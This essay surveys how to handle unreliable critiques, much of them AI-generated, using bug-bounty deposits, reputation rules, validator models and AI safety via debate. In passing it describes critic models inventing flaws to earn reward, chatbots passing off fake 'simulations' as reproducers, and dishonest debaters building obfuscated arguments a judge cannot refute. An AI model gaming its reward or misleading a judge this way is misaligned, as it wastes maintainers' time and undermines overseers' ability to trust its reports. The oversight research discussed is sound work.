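*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed an "attention bond" against spam, in which an unknown sender has to stake an amount set by the recipient to get a message delivered. After reading the message, the recipient decides whether to keep the money. The sender already knows what the message contains, while the recipient has to spend time finding out, so the bond shifts the sorting to the sender, who can do it with less effort. An AI critic, however, may not know whether its claim is true, so a bond works only if it makes the critic, or the person running it, find out.

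In the simplest version of their model, the average charge that is best for society equals the recipient's average net loss per message. If checking a report costs $108 (an hour and a half at $72 an hour) and the average report is worth $60 to the project, that charge is $48. But a recipient who keeps the money gains by charging more than this, especially when senders have a lot to gain. A bounty programme that keeps deposits likewise has a reason to reject valid reports. Cohen worries about an extreme case in which scammers offer bounties on fake projects full of flaws, collect the fees and never pay a reward.

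One solution is for the programme to keep none of the money. Loder and colleagues consider giving it to charity or the government, and a reader of Cohen's post also suggests charity. The Ethereum Foundation, which runs a bounty for the software behind the Ethereum blockchain, requires a non-refundable "burn", in which reporters destroy a small amount of Ethereum's currency. This removes the temptation to reject good reports, but even a reporter who is certain of a real flaw has to pay, and the people who check the reports get no compensation.

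Money from deposits may not be much use to maintainers. A $5 deposit pays for about four minutes of an engineer's time at $72 an hour. A company could use larger deposits to hire help, but they wouldn't give more time to a volunteer who has three hours a week for curl.

A deposit can also deter the wrong people. Suppose each report has a 20% chance of earning $500 and an 80% chance of losing a $100 deposit, for an average gain of $20. A student with one report will probably lose $100, and may decide not to risk it. A company with 1,000 such reports can expect to gain about $20,000 and is very unlikely to lose money overall, so it will send them all, including about 800 that are wrong. The cost may hardly matter to a scanning service that isn't looking for rewards. Deposits on all 45 of OSS Scanner's claims about curl would have totaled $225 at Decred's rate.

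If a project pays no rewards, R is zero, and any deposit will deter people who only want to help unless they are certain of being right or willing to risk losing the money. That would now apply to curl, which has ended its bounty. Even before it ended, Stenberg thought a fee would be a hostile step for a project that aims to be open to everyone. In January 2026, he added practical objections, including the difficulty of charging people in many countries and the work of handling returns and disputed payments. Fraud is another problem. Lim (2008) argues in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* that hijacked computers may make attention bonds unworkable for email.

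### Reputation as a deposit

A reputation rule puts a critic's record at stake instead of cash. HackerOne introduced one in 2016 and described it in *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*. A company could set a minimum "Signal", a score based on how a researcher's earlier reports had turned out, and researchers below that minimum could send only a limited number of reports.

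Laszka and colleagues cite HackerOne's own estimate that 54% of submissions were invalid before the platform began working on the problem, and around 25% were invalid with these measures in place. That is a large improvement, but we can't tell from it how many valid reports the rules kept out. Of every 100 earlier reports, 46 were valid. If all 46 still arrived, the invalid ones must have fallen from 54 to about 15. If the rules also kept out half of the valid reports, 23 valid and about 8 invalid ones would remain, and the invalid share would still be around 25%. The figures also come from a time when few people could produce a plausible report without doing some work.

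Node.js began requiring a minimum HackerOne Signal score of 1.0 after receiving over 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January, more than its team could handle. According to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), newcomers with no score have been unable to submit through HackerOne since 19 February. They have to contact the security team through a chat service instead. Because Node.js changed its entry rule at nearly the same time as its rewards ended, it is a less useful test of what happens when rewards end.

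Newcomers get such harsh treatment because accounts are easy to open. If a new account had more rights than one with a bad record, people with bad records would open new accounts. Loder and colleagues cite Friedman and Resnick, who showed that newcomers to any open community must "pay their dues" unless the community charges for access.

Under HackerOne's current *Signal Requirements*, people below a programme's threshold, including newcomers, get three trial reports. A confirmed report restores all three. A trial report that duplicates a valid one restores one, as long as the earlier report was not public, so an honest researcher who merely came second doesn't lose a trial report. Someone who uses up all three has to wait 90 days.

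Three attempts are not many when most reports fail. If each report has a 15% chance of being confirmed, as at curl, the chance that all three fail is 0.85³, or 61%, so most newcomers as good as curl's average reporter would have to wait. Even with a 50% chance per report, one newcomer in eight would have to wait.

The alternative is to make new identities harder to get. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026) reports that researchers now have to verify their identity before submitting to a bounty programme, though programmes that pay nothing remain open to all. Verification makes bans and limits harder to evade, but it excludes people who need to stay anonymous.

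A limit on each critic's open reports encourages critics to submit their best claims first. With a limit of five, OSS Scanner's 45 claims about curl would have arrived in at least nine batches. There would have been little basis for choosing the first five, however, since the scanner rated 44 of the claims as low-severity. A limit spreads the work of checking over time, but reduces the total only if critics drop their weaker claims. It also restricts the most productive researchers, such as those at Aisle, unless the project makes exceptions for them.

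A project can also make payment depend on accuracy. According to a commenter on Cohen's post, Sherlock, a platform for security competitions, pays researchers only if they have at least two valid findings and more than 20% of their submissions are valid. Someone with two valid findings out of nine submissions qualifies, but would lose the whole payment after a tenth, invalid submission. The rule works like a deposit but requires no money up front. However, a newcomer with a single excellent finding earns nothing.

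Any accuracy rule depends on what counts as valid. OSS Scanner's claims about curl would fail Sherlock's test if only vulnerabilities counted (11% of claims), but would pass easily if ordinary bugs also counted (91%). A rule strict enough to exclude those claims could also exclude the tool that found curl's most dangerous flaw in years.

### Questions, bans and public shaming at curl

curl tried cheaper deterrents before it closed its bounty. In May 2025, in an announcement quoted by Willison (2025), Stenberg said that everyone who reported a flaw through HackerOne would have to state whether they had used AI. Those who said yes could expect questions to test whether they understood their own report. He also promised to ban anyone who submitted AI slop immediately.

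Brockmeier writes that people answered the question about AI use honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting to it. This is not surprising, since only people who admitted it were asked extra questions. The question would be useless now even if everyone answered truthfully, since every recent report to curl has involved AI.

Bans failed because people could open a new account the next day. Losing an account matters much more to an established researcher than to a stranger, so a ban hardly deters strangers. Stenberg suspected that bans might work slightly better on GitHub, where people tend to keep their accounts for longer. A strict ban also punishes honest mistakes. One of OSS Scanner's 45 claims was completely wrong, and few maintainers would want to lose the other 44 because of it.

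According to Brockmeier, public shaming worked to some extent, but not enough to stop the reports. By July 2025, Stenberg's public list of AI slop had 21 entries. Shaming, like banning, works less well on people with no reputation to lose. It may also frighten off a beginner who has found a real flaw but isn't sure.

Stenberg (2025) also wanted to try a reputation threshold, but wrote in *A future off HackerOne?* that HackerOne had no such setting. HackerOne had announced one nine years earlier, so either it was not available to curl or he didn't know about it. He could have accepted reports and immediately closed those from people with low scores, but he rejected this workaround as disrespectful.

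None of this stopped the share of genuine reports from falling before the bounty ended. When an audience member at his talk in early 2026 asked for advice, Stenberg said that every way of limiting reports makes it harder to submit them at all.

### Asking for a reproducer or a fix

Requiring a reproducer used to discourage people who were not prepared to work, and it gave the adjudicator a quick way to see the problem. AI has nearly ended the deterrent effect, since producing a reproducer now takes, in Stenberg's words, "a prompt or two". A reproducer still saves the adjudicator time, because running a working example is much quicker than reconstructing one from a description. But all 45 of OSS Scanner's claims came with a reproducer, and 40 were not vulnerabilities, so requiring one would not have turned any of those 40 away.

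The Ethereum Foundation usually requires anyone who reports a flaw in the programs that run the Ethereum network to reproduce it on a small test network, or in a test that starts from a realistic state of the blockchain. A unit test, which runs one piece of code in isolation, is not enough, because other parts of the system might prevent the attack. The foundation also rejects flaws that appear only in impossible situations. Its instructions address AI agents directly and include a checklist, so a critic's own AI can apply the rules before anyone pays to submit. According to its submission form, the foundation does not reply to people who don't supply a way to reproduce the flaw.

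Rules like these make the critic help show whether a flaw matters. Similarly, curl could require a reproducer to use a combination of options found in a real application. That would exclude many of the odd sequences that AI tools now produce, but it could also exclude flaws that are dangerous in private applications, which the reporter can't see.

The reproducer has to run the real software. The commenter on Cohen's post, who had seen judges work through hundreds of reports in a security competition, says that chatbots tend to write Python "simulations" that are hard to follow or disprove. A simulation may only show a flaw in the critic's idea of the program rather than in the program itself.

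Even a sensible demand for a reproducer excludes people who notice a flaw by reading the code but can't build an attack. It may also exclude flaws that appear only on unusual hardware or once in many thousands of runs. AI tools will help some of these people, but the rarest failures will remain hard to demonstrate.

A proposed fix can save the maintainer some writing and provides another check. After the maintainer applies the fix, the reproducer should stop working and the project's existing tests should still pass. If the reproducer behaves exactly as before, either it or the fix is faulty. Meeting both conditions doesn't show that the original code was wrong, though. A bad fix can also introduce a flaw, as one of the scanner's would have done. Requiring a fix also excludes people who understand an attack but don't know the project's code well enough to repair it.

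### When there is no program to run

A critic of an argument can often supply evidence that is easier to check than the whole argument, though not a reproducer in the usual sense. The right kind of evidence depends on the criticism.

| Criticism | What the critic could supply | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion doesn't follow | A case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false | Whether such cases are realistic |
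| A figure is wrong | A recalculation from the paper's own data | Whether the conclusion depends on the figure |
| An experiment lacks a control | A rival explanation and a result that would rule it out | Whether the rival is plausible |
| Something is missing | A list of the places where the critic looked | Whether the omission matters |
| The result is trivial | An earlier work with the same result, if there is one | Nearly everything else |

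Take the claim that fabricated reports to curl stopped because curl stopped paying for them. A useful critic would name the rival cause discussed earlier, better AI models, and cite the fall in invalid reports at Microsoft. An adjudicator can check both points fairly quickly. They show that the timing alone doesn't establish the conclusion, though it could still be true. Replying only that correlation is not causation is less useful, because anyone could say that about almost any such argument without reading it.

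Requiring critics to supply evidence would probably stop some careless complaints. A reviewer who has to list the places searched for a missing experiment may find it in the appendix. But it also favours flaws that are easy to demonstrate over those that matter most. An AI critic could supply thirty correct recalculations, none of which affects the conclusion, while an experienced reader who doubts that the experiment measures the right thing may have no comparable evidence. So for arguments, it seems better to use the evidence to decide which critiques to read first than to reject every critique that lacks it.

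## Using a second AI to check the first one's critiques

Asking critics for evidence helps only if someone examines it, and another AI could do this. One model proposes as many flaws as it can. A second model, the validator, then checks whether each flaw is real and whether it matters, and people see only the flaws that pass both checks.

Using a second AI as a validator rests on the hope that judging a claimed flaw is easier than finding one, for a machine as well as for a person. The critic that examined 1,000 functions made 18 true claims and 98 false ones. A validator that passes 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones would leave about 16 true and 10 false, raising precision from 16% to 62%. At half an hour per claim, people would spend 13 hours checking instead of 58, but they would miss about two of the real flaws.

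### How OSVerify proposes and sorts errors

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces OSVerify, a system of this kind for mathematics. It is meant for hard problems where an AI can write hundreds of attempted solutions, few are right, and only an expert can tell which.

OSVerify first has a model split a solution into two consecutive parts, then split each part again unless it is too small to divide. Two rounds of splitting give up to seven pieces, counting the whole solution. For each piece, the model reads the problem and the full solution, concentrates on that piece, and lists any errors it suspects. Checking the whole solution can show that a proof answers the wrong question, while small pieces make it easier to catch a faulty step.

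The validator then receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It labels the error "not real", "minor" or "substantial", matching the division into false, minor and serious critiques.

Nie and colleagues give an example of a substantial error in a proof about a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The proof wrongly assumed that every cut runs all the way across, so that the pieces form parallel strips. If the top half is one piece and a vertical cut divides the bottom half into two, no three pieces share a corner, but the vertical cut stops halfway up. The rest of the proof relied on the strips, so it failed. The experts who prepared the test collection had labelled this proof valid, and Nie and colleagues corrected the label when they rechecked the collection.

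OSVerify asks the validator about each proposed error 16 times and counts the "substantial" answers. The solution's score is the highest count for any one error, and OSVerify rejects the solution if that score reaches a set threshold. It uses the highest count because one fatal gap ruins a proof. But the more false critiques the first model makes of a sound solution, the more likely OSVerify is to reject it. If the validator wrongly confirmed 2% of false critiques, independently of one another, OSVerify would reject 8% of sound solutions with four false critiques and 33% of those with twenty.

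For one collection of 200 solutions, the first model flagged 672 possible errors. Judging each one 16 times would take more than 10,000 verdicts, too many for any human adjudicator.

### What the validator saves

Valid solutions are rare in this setting, so losing one is costly. Nie and colleagues therefore fix the largest share of valid solutions that OSVerify may wrongly reject, for example 5%, and then try to reject as many invalid ones as possible. Let b be the share of solutions that are invalid, r the share of those that the system rejects, and f the share of valid solutions it wrongly rejects. For each valid solution that reaches an expert, the average number of solutions the expert has to review is

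1 + b × (1 − r) / [(1 − b) × (1 − f)].

The 1 in the formula counts the valid solution, and the rest counts the invalid ones the expert reviews along with it. If 5% of solutions are valid and nothing filters them, the expert reviews 20 solutions for each valid one.

The table shows how many invalid solutions the system rejected when it was allowed to wrongly reject at most 5% of the valid ones. "Voting" means the same model judged each whole solution 16 times.

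| Collection | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

If 5% of solutions are valid and the rates match those on Putnam100, an expert would review about 13 solutions per valid one after voting, 7 after OSVerify and 3 with the trained validator. OSVerify let through 52% fewer invalid solutions than voting on Putnam100, and 46% fewer on average across the three collections. Training the validator raised the average reduction to 57%, but made the result on Hard2Verify slightly worse. The reductions are larger when compared with no filter.

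The researchers chose the thresholds in the table using the test's answers, which nobody could do in practice. In a fairer trial, they set the threshold on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and wrongly rejected 2 of 50 valid ones, which is close to the figures in the table. With the same procedure, voting could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting every solution. However, each collection has only 35 to 50 valid solutions, so a 5% limit allows only one or two wrong rejections.

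Nie and colleagues tested whether a named error is easier to judge than a whole solution. They measured AUROC, the chance that a checker ranks a randomly chosen item that deserves rejection as more suspicious than a randomly chosen item that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect checker gets 1. On the research problems, the same model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors one at a time.

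That is a large gain, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. People decided which solutions were valid, but another AI, GPT-6 Astra, decided which proposed errors were substantial, so part of the 0.90 may be one model agreeing with another. The higher figure also excludes errors the first model never proposed. Those missed errors help explain why OSVerify still let through 42% of the invalid research solutions.

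The researchers used fairly weak models in these tests to imitate problems too hard for the checker to solve. With stronger models, they had OSVerify review 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central mathematical problem. It found mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. Nie and colleagues don't say how many unfounded objections the experts had to read.

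### A right score for invented reasons

Developers can also use a validator to train the critic to invent fewer flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started with a critic that listed the problems in a mathematical proof and then marked the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depended on how close that mark was to an expert's, so it could earn full reward while inventing the flaws.

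To close this loophole, the researchers had mathematicians grade the critic's written analyses. They used the grades to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the problems exist and whether they justify the mark. The critic's reward then became

format score × accuracy of the mark × quality of the analysis.

The format score only measures whether the answer has the required parts. Because the terms are multiplied, a critic whose analysis scores zero gets no reward, even if its mark is exactly right. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the marks stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier measured that improvement, so the critic may partly have learned to write what the meta-verifier scores highly.

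Shao and colleagues then used the two models to label new proofs. The critic analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier judged each reported problem several times. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest mark, the proof received that mark. If it upheld none of the reported problems, the proof received full marks. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

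Critics without this training often give bad reasons for correct verdicts. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge 888 AI-written proofs and compared their explanations with experts' notes. Of the invalid proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 73% but correctly explained the flaw in only 55%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with wrong or incomplete reasons. A person who received those critiques would have looked for a flaw in the wrong place.

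GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs. In 94 of these cases, it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as a serious fault. It misjudged the importance of what it found, much like the scanner that labeled 36 ordinary bugs in curl as vulnerabilities.

Kong and colleagues trained their own, smaller model to judge proofs. Rewarding it for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 67% to 72%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the gain could be luck, but it suggests that checking a critic's reasons doesn't have to make its verdicts worse.

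### Checking review comments against the paper

PremiseCheck, published in October 2026, applies a similar division to the comments of peer reviewers, who may be people or AI systems. Song and colleagues wanted to avoid having an expensive language model reread the whole paper for every comment, so they give it only the comment. Its only task is to rewrite the comment as one to six explicit premises, including any the reviewer left unstated. For example, the question "Did the authors test other models?" suggests that the paper doesn't test them.

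A much cheaper model called Jev reads the paper and returns only the probability that a statement is true of it. Jev first estimates whether each premise in a reviewer's comment is about the paper or about general knowledge, because asking whether "method Y is a standard baseline" is true "according to the paper" would make a correct premise look false. It then estimates the probability that each premise is true, and the lowest probability becomes the comment's score. One reviewer complained that a paper never summarised its takeaways. Jev gave that premise a 4% chance of being true, and the authors' reply pointed out that each experiment section ended with such a summary.

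The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100, with GPT-5.5 reading the whole paper for each comment as the comparison.

| Field | GPT-5.5 | PremiseCheck | PremiseCheck's cost relative to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 63.2 | 63.0 | 51% |
| Machine learning | 66.9 | 68.7 | 47% |
| Natural sciences | 67.8 | 67.5 | 47% |

Dividing comments clearly helps Jev, which scored 49.9 on language-processing reviews when it had to judge whole comments, no better than guessing. However, the saving depends on checking comments one at a time, as a tool might do while a reviewer is still writing. If the review is finished, GPT-5.5 can check all its comments together. With this method, it scored 67.8 on the language-processing reviews at 8% of the original cost, while PremiseCheck scored 69.0 at 20%.

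Scores in the 60s are not much use for deciding automatically which comments are false. Among the 5% of language-processing comments that PremiseCheck ranked most suspicious, factual errors were two to three times as common as in a random sample. Because under 5% of all language-processing comments contain an error, only about 10% to 14% of the flagged ones would contain one. The flags can still help a person decide what to read. An area chair who read the three most suspicious comments on each paper, with all comments checked together, would find an error in 40% of the papers that had one.

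OSVerify's validator scored 0.90 on proposed errors in proofs. Checking comments on papers is much harder, partly because of who makes the false critiques. OSVerify's first model is supposed to over-report, so many of its false critiques are probably crude. False comments in peer review come mostly from experts who read the paper but misunderstood or overlooked something. Their mistakes are likely to be plausible, and the passage that refutes them can be anywhere in the paper.

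Reviewers' comments are also vaguer than steps in a proof. Three annotators examined a sample of PremiseCheck's failures. On the language-processing reviews, they traced 58% of the false alarms to the rewriting step, where a premise had added to, redirected or blurred what the reviewer said. When people wrote the premises, Jev was as accurate as GPT-5.5.

Finally, the correct answer is less certain. In language processing, the annotators considered the label questionable for 40% of the sampled errors that PremiseCheck had missed. If experts can't agree whether a comment is wrong, no checker can score close to 100. The gap between PremiseCheck and OSVerify is also smaller than it looks. An AI supplied the labels for OSVerify's 0.90, and on whole solutions labelled by people, its model scored 0.68, about the same as PremiseCheck.

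PremiseCheck doesn't try to judge how important a critique is. When Song and colleagues also counted unimportant concerns and unreasonable requests as errors, PremiseCheck did worse than GPT-5.5. It could therefore help with false critiques, but not with large numbers of minor ones.

### Security pipelines

A validator can test a claimed flaw in software by running the program, an option it usually lacks with proofs and papers. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (May 2026) describes MDASH, a system of more than 100 AI agents that uses this approach. One set of agents scans the code and proposes vulnerabilities. A second set argues for and against each one, mainly over whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and exploit it. MDASH then merges duplicates and, for suitable kinds of bug, builds an input that should trigger the flaw and runs the program on it.

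The last step can require specialist knowledge. The engineers had to write an extension that can construct a valid log file to prove flaws in the Windows component that manages log files. The company writes that without the extension, such findings would have joined the backlog.

MDASH helped Microsoft find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows networking and related services, four of them critical. In a private test program with 21 planted flaws, it found all 21 and reported nothing false. That is encouraging, but a system whose reports are wrong one time in ten would still get 21 right in a row about 11% of the time, and a small program with 21 planted flaws has a far higher base rate of flaws than Windows. Microsoft doesn't give a false-positive rate for the scans of real Windows code, or say how many proposed flaws the agents discarded there and how many of the rest its engineers rejected.

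In November, GitHub and Microsoft described a pilot that used MDASH to help six open-source projects. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 checked reports, which the projects received privately. A Taiwanese news report, *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026), adds that GitHub's security staff removed duplicates, then seven Microsoft researchers checked the findings by hand and worked out fixes. By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes.

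At least 56% of the reports described something worth fixing, and the share may be much higher, since the other 44 could still have been in the queue. We can't work out what share of its findings the pilot discarded, because the total is given only as "thousands". It would be 95% for 2,000 findings and 99% for 9,000. 商傳媒 doesn't say how many of the discarded findings were duplicates, how many were false and how many were minor, or whether anyone rechecked them.

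The pilot also relied heavily on people. The researchers spent about two days on each project. That comes to roughly an hour for each report they sent if one person did the work, or nearly seven hours if all seven worked both days. The maintainers saved time because Microsoft's staff did the checking for them, and few projects can count on that. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-editing program, said it used to take half an hour to an hour just to read and understand a security report.

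### True critiques that nobody sees

A validator's mistakes have opposite effects in these systems, depending on what happens to a critique that it confirms.

| Validator's mistake | OSVerify: a confirmed critique removes the work | MDASH: a confirmed critique goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts a false critique | A valid solution is lost | A person wastes time |
| It dismisses a serious critique | An expert reviews a bad solution | The flaw stays in the software |

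In both cases, wrongly accepting something wastes time, while wrongly rejecting it loses something that nobody will notice is missing. OSVerify therefore prioritizes limiting wrongly rejected solutions over saving time. A security filter should likewise limit the number of serious critiques it dismisses, even though this lets more false ones through.

How many real flaws it is acceptable to lose depends on how much time the adjudicators have. In the example of the 1,000 functions, the validator saves 45 hours and loses 1.8 real flaws on average, or one for every 25 hours saved. A team with enough time to check all 116 claims might reasonably choose not to use the validator, especially if a missed flaw could let an attacker in. But a team with only 13 hours could check just 26 claims. It would confirm about four real flaws if it picked those claims at random, and about 16 if it used the validator.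 An overloaded team can therefore benefit greatly from a filter that loses some real flaws, because without the filter it would miss more of them among the claims it had no time to check.

To find out how many real flaws a validator wrongly dismisses, someone has to check a sample of the critiques it dismissed. This takes a lot of work if the validator is good. If 2% of the dismissed critiques are true, a sample of 20 will contain none of them about two times in three. The sample has to be about 150 to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

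It takes less work to test whether a system finds flaws that people already know about. Microsoft ran MDASH on versions of two Windows components from before it had fixed certain vulnerabilities. MDASH found 96% of 28 known cases in one component and all 7 in the other. These figures cover the whole system, so a flaw counts as missed whether the scanner overlooked it or the validator dismissed it. They don't show how well MDASH finds kinds of flaw that nobody has found yet.

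### When the critic and the validator make the same mistake

A validator adds information only if it catches mistakes that the critic makes. In the example, passing the validator raised a claim's chance of being true from 16% to 62%, because true claims passed nine times as often as false ones. But if both models misunderstand the same feature of the programming language, false claims based on that misunderstanding pass as often as true ones. For these claims, the chance stays at 16% even though a second model has approved them. The 80 agents that endorsed an imaginary flaw in OpenSSL show that adding more validators may not help.

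Microsoft's MDASH treats a claim as more credible if the opposing agent can't refute it. That is sensible when the opponent understands the code well enough to refute a false claim, but otherwise its failure is very weak evidence that the claim is true. MDASH partly guards against this by using several different models, including one as an independent second opinion.

It isn't clear how different the two models need to be. Kong and colleagues examined the invalid proofs accepted by GPT-5.5 and by a much weaker model from another developer. The weaker model accepted more than twice as many, but in each case faulty reasoning and incomplete or badly connected arguments accounted for well over 80% of the misses. The models may have missed different proofs, but they had trouble with the same kinds of error. But in *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) used an OpenAI model to attack economic theory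 written by an Anthropic model, and the pair caught three of its own false claims. This was a single project, and Koren warns that the resulting mathematics is unverified.

Testing a claimed flaw by running the program is better protection than asking a second model, because the result doesn't depend on either model's assessment of the code. The result can still mislead if the model that claimed the flaw also designs the test, as with the chatbot "simulations" that demonstrate a flaw only in an imitation of the software.

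### Who checks the validator?

If a critic needs a validator, the validator may need one too, and so on. Shao and colleagues argue that each step gets easier because checking a reported problem takes less skill than finding it. That seems right for errors of fact, but the chain still has to end in evidence other than a model's opinion. For MDASH, that evidence can be a crash that the engineers can reproduce. For DeepSeekMath-V2, it was grades from mathematicians and later spot checks against experts, so the validator can be trusted only on proofs similar to the ones those people examined.

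Judgements of importance are harder to anchor in this way. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test kept only judgements in which they were strongly confident. On the 92 pairs that remained, an experienced human would agree with the chosen answer an estimated 77% of the time.

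The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so that result is barely distinguishable from chance.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the model had a fair chance, since the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model used little text and couldn't search the web. More effort might well raise both scores. Choosing between two proposals is also a different task from judging a critique, and the answer counted as right is only the one a group of researchers preferred.

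Still, a validator deciding whether a criticism of a safety experiment matters needs much the same kind of judgement. Until models get better at this, it seems safer to let a validator discard only the critiques it can show are false, and to use its assessment of importance only to decide which of the rest people read first.

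## Debate: limiting how much the judge has to check

Debate is meant to reduce how much of each dispute a person has to examine, whereas a validator reduces how many critiques reach that person. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements before a human judge picks the winner. Only one side can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test in each setting.

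Debate can also serve as a rule for handling critiques, with one AI defending a piece of work and another attacking it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the defender traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The critic attacks one step, a call to a software library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the code.

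### From 1,000 steps to one

Suppose an argument has 1,000 basic steps, and its conclusion holds only if all of them are right. The defender first presents it as ten claims, each covering 100 steps, and the critic chooses one to attack. The defender splits that claim into ten claims of ten steps each, and the critic chooses again. In the third round, the defender lists the ten steps in the chosen claim, the critic picks one, and the judge checks it. The critic wins if that step is wrong, and otherwise the defender wins.

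At six minutes a step, checking the whole argument would take the judge 100 hours, but the debate takes the judge six minutes. The critic may also object that ten smaller claims don't add up to the larger one, in which case the judge checks that inference instead. Finding one step correct is, by itself, very weak evidence that the other 999 are correct. It supports the whole argument only because a capable critic who knew of a flaw would have led the judge to it.

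Irving and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a dispute over how many prime numbers are below some limit. The defender states the total for the whole range and its lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, so the critic picks a half with a wrong count, and the defender splits it the same way. With a limit of a million, about 20 rounds narrow the dispute to a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

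*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by the number of bits the judge has to read. If the defender writes out a computation of a million elementary logical operations, the critic can point to a faulty one, and the judge needs to read at most 23 bits. Twenty give the operation's position, and the other three are its two inputs and its claimed result. This assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic can always find the fault.

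### What happens to a flood of objections

Irving and colleagues allow only one line of argument, and a debater who switches to another loses. A critic with 50 objections to the 1,000-step argument therefore has to choose one. If one is true and 49 are false, the critic should argue the true one, and the other 49 don't improve the critic's chances of winning. If all 50 are false, the critic is no better off than with a single false objection. The judge spends six minutes in either case.

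The saving can disappear if the defender has to answer every objection. Fifty objections would then give the judge 50 final steps to check, which would take five hours. A critic who objected to every step would bring the judge's time back to 100 hours, and the defender would also have to split up the entire argument.

The one-objection rule alone does not discourage false objections. Since one side has to lose, a critic who finds nothing wrong loses by conceding, so it might as well object and hope that the judge makes a mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a rule that could help, although they introduced it to stop debates from going in circles. A debater gives up a small part of its score each time it chooses where the argument goes next, and the debate ends if neither side is willing to do so. Unlike a deposit on a bug report, these points are never returned. If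 a win is worth one point and each choice takes away 0.05, a critic who expects to make three choices should object only if its chance of winning is above 15%.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that in their tests with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew to be wrong, although neither could say where the mistake was. They call this an obfuscated argument.

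For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is impractical. The defender claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and makes a separate statement for each range that it contains no factor. The critic knows that at least one of these statements is false, but could reliably identify a false one only by finding a factor.

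If the 1,000-step argument has one flaw that nobody can locate, the critic has to guess. It has a one-in-ten chance of choosing correctly in each round, so it has a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching the faulty step. In the other 999 cases, the judge checks a correct step and rules for the defender, even though the defender's conclusion is false.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the example with primes would fool a judge for long, since the critic could explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. They were more worried by the physics questions in their tests. As far as they could tell, for every one of those questions a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument that looked no different from an honest one.

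The reverse problem matters more for false critiques. Suppose all 1,000 steps are right, and the critic says there is probably a mistake somewhere but can't say where, so the defender has no particular step to defend. A judge who thought each step had a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, would give the whole argument only a 37% chance of being right. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the judge would need to be about 99.995% sure of each step. In the physics debates, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim before the honest side could win. Barnes and Christiano think this requirement is probably unreasonable.

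The judge sees almost the same thing whether a long argument is sound or has a hidden flaw: the argument, a critic who doubts it, and a sample of steps that all turn out to be correct. If the judge requires critics to locate the flaw, obfuscated arguments win. If a general doubt is enough, a critic can defeat any long and delicate argument with one sentence, and the defender can refute that doubt only by going through every step.

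### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits how much the judge has to check by making the defender write out every step in a form that a person could check. The critic reads all the steps and names a faulty one, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that the honest side can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, while doing little more work than the original task required. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

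This moves most of the checking from the judge to the critic. It works only if the critic can predict what a person would say about any step, and the researchers concede that this assumption may overestimate AI systems' abilities.

They also have a version for questions on which people disagree. In their example, an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a clear flaw. The defender has to estimate how many people would agree, say three-quarters. If the critic disputes the estimate, the judge polls people and checks whether the share who agree is close enough to it.

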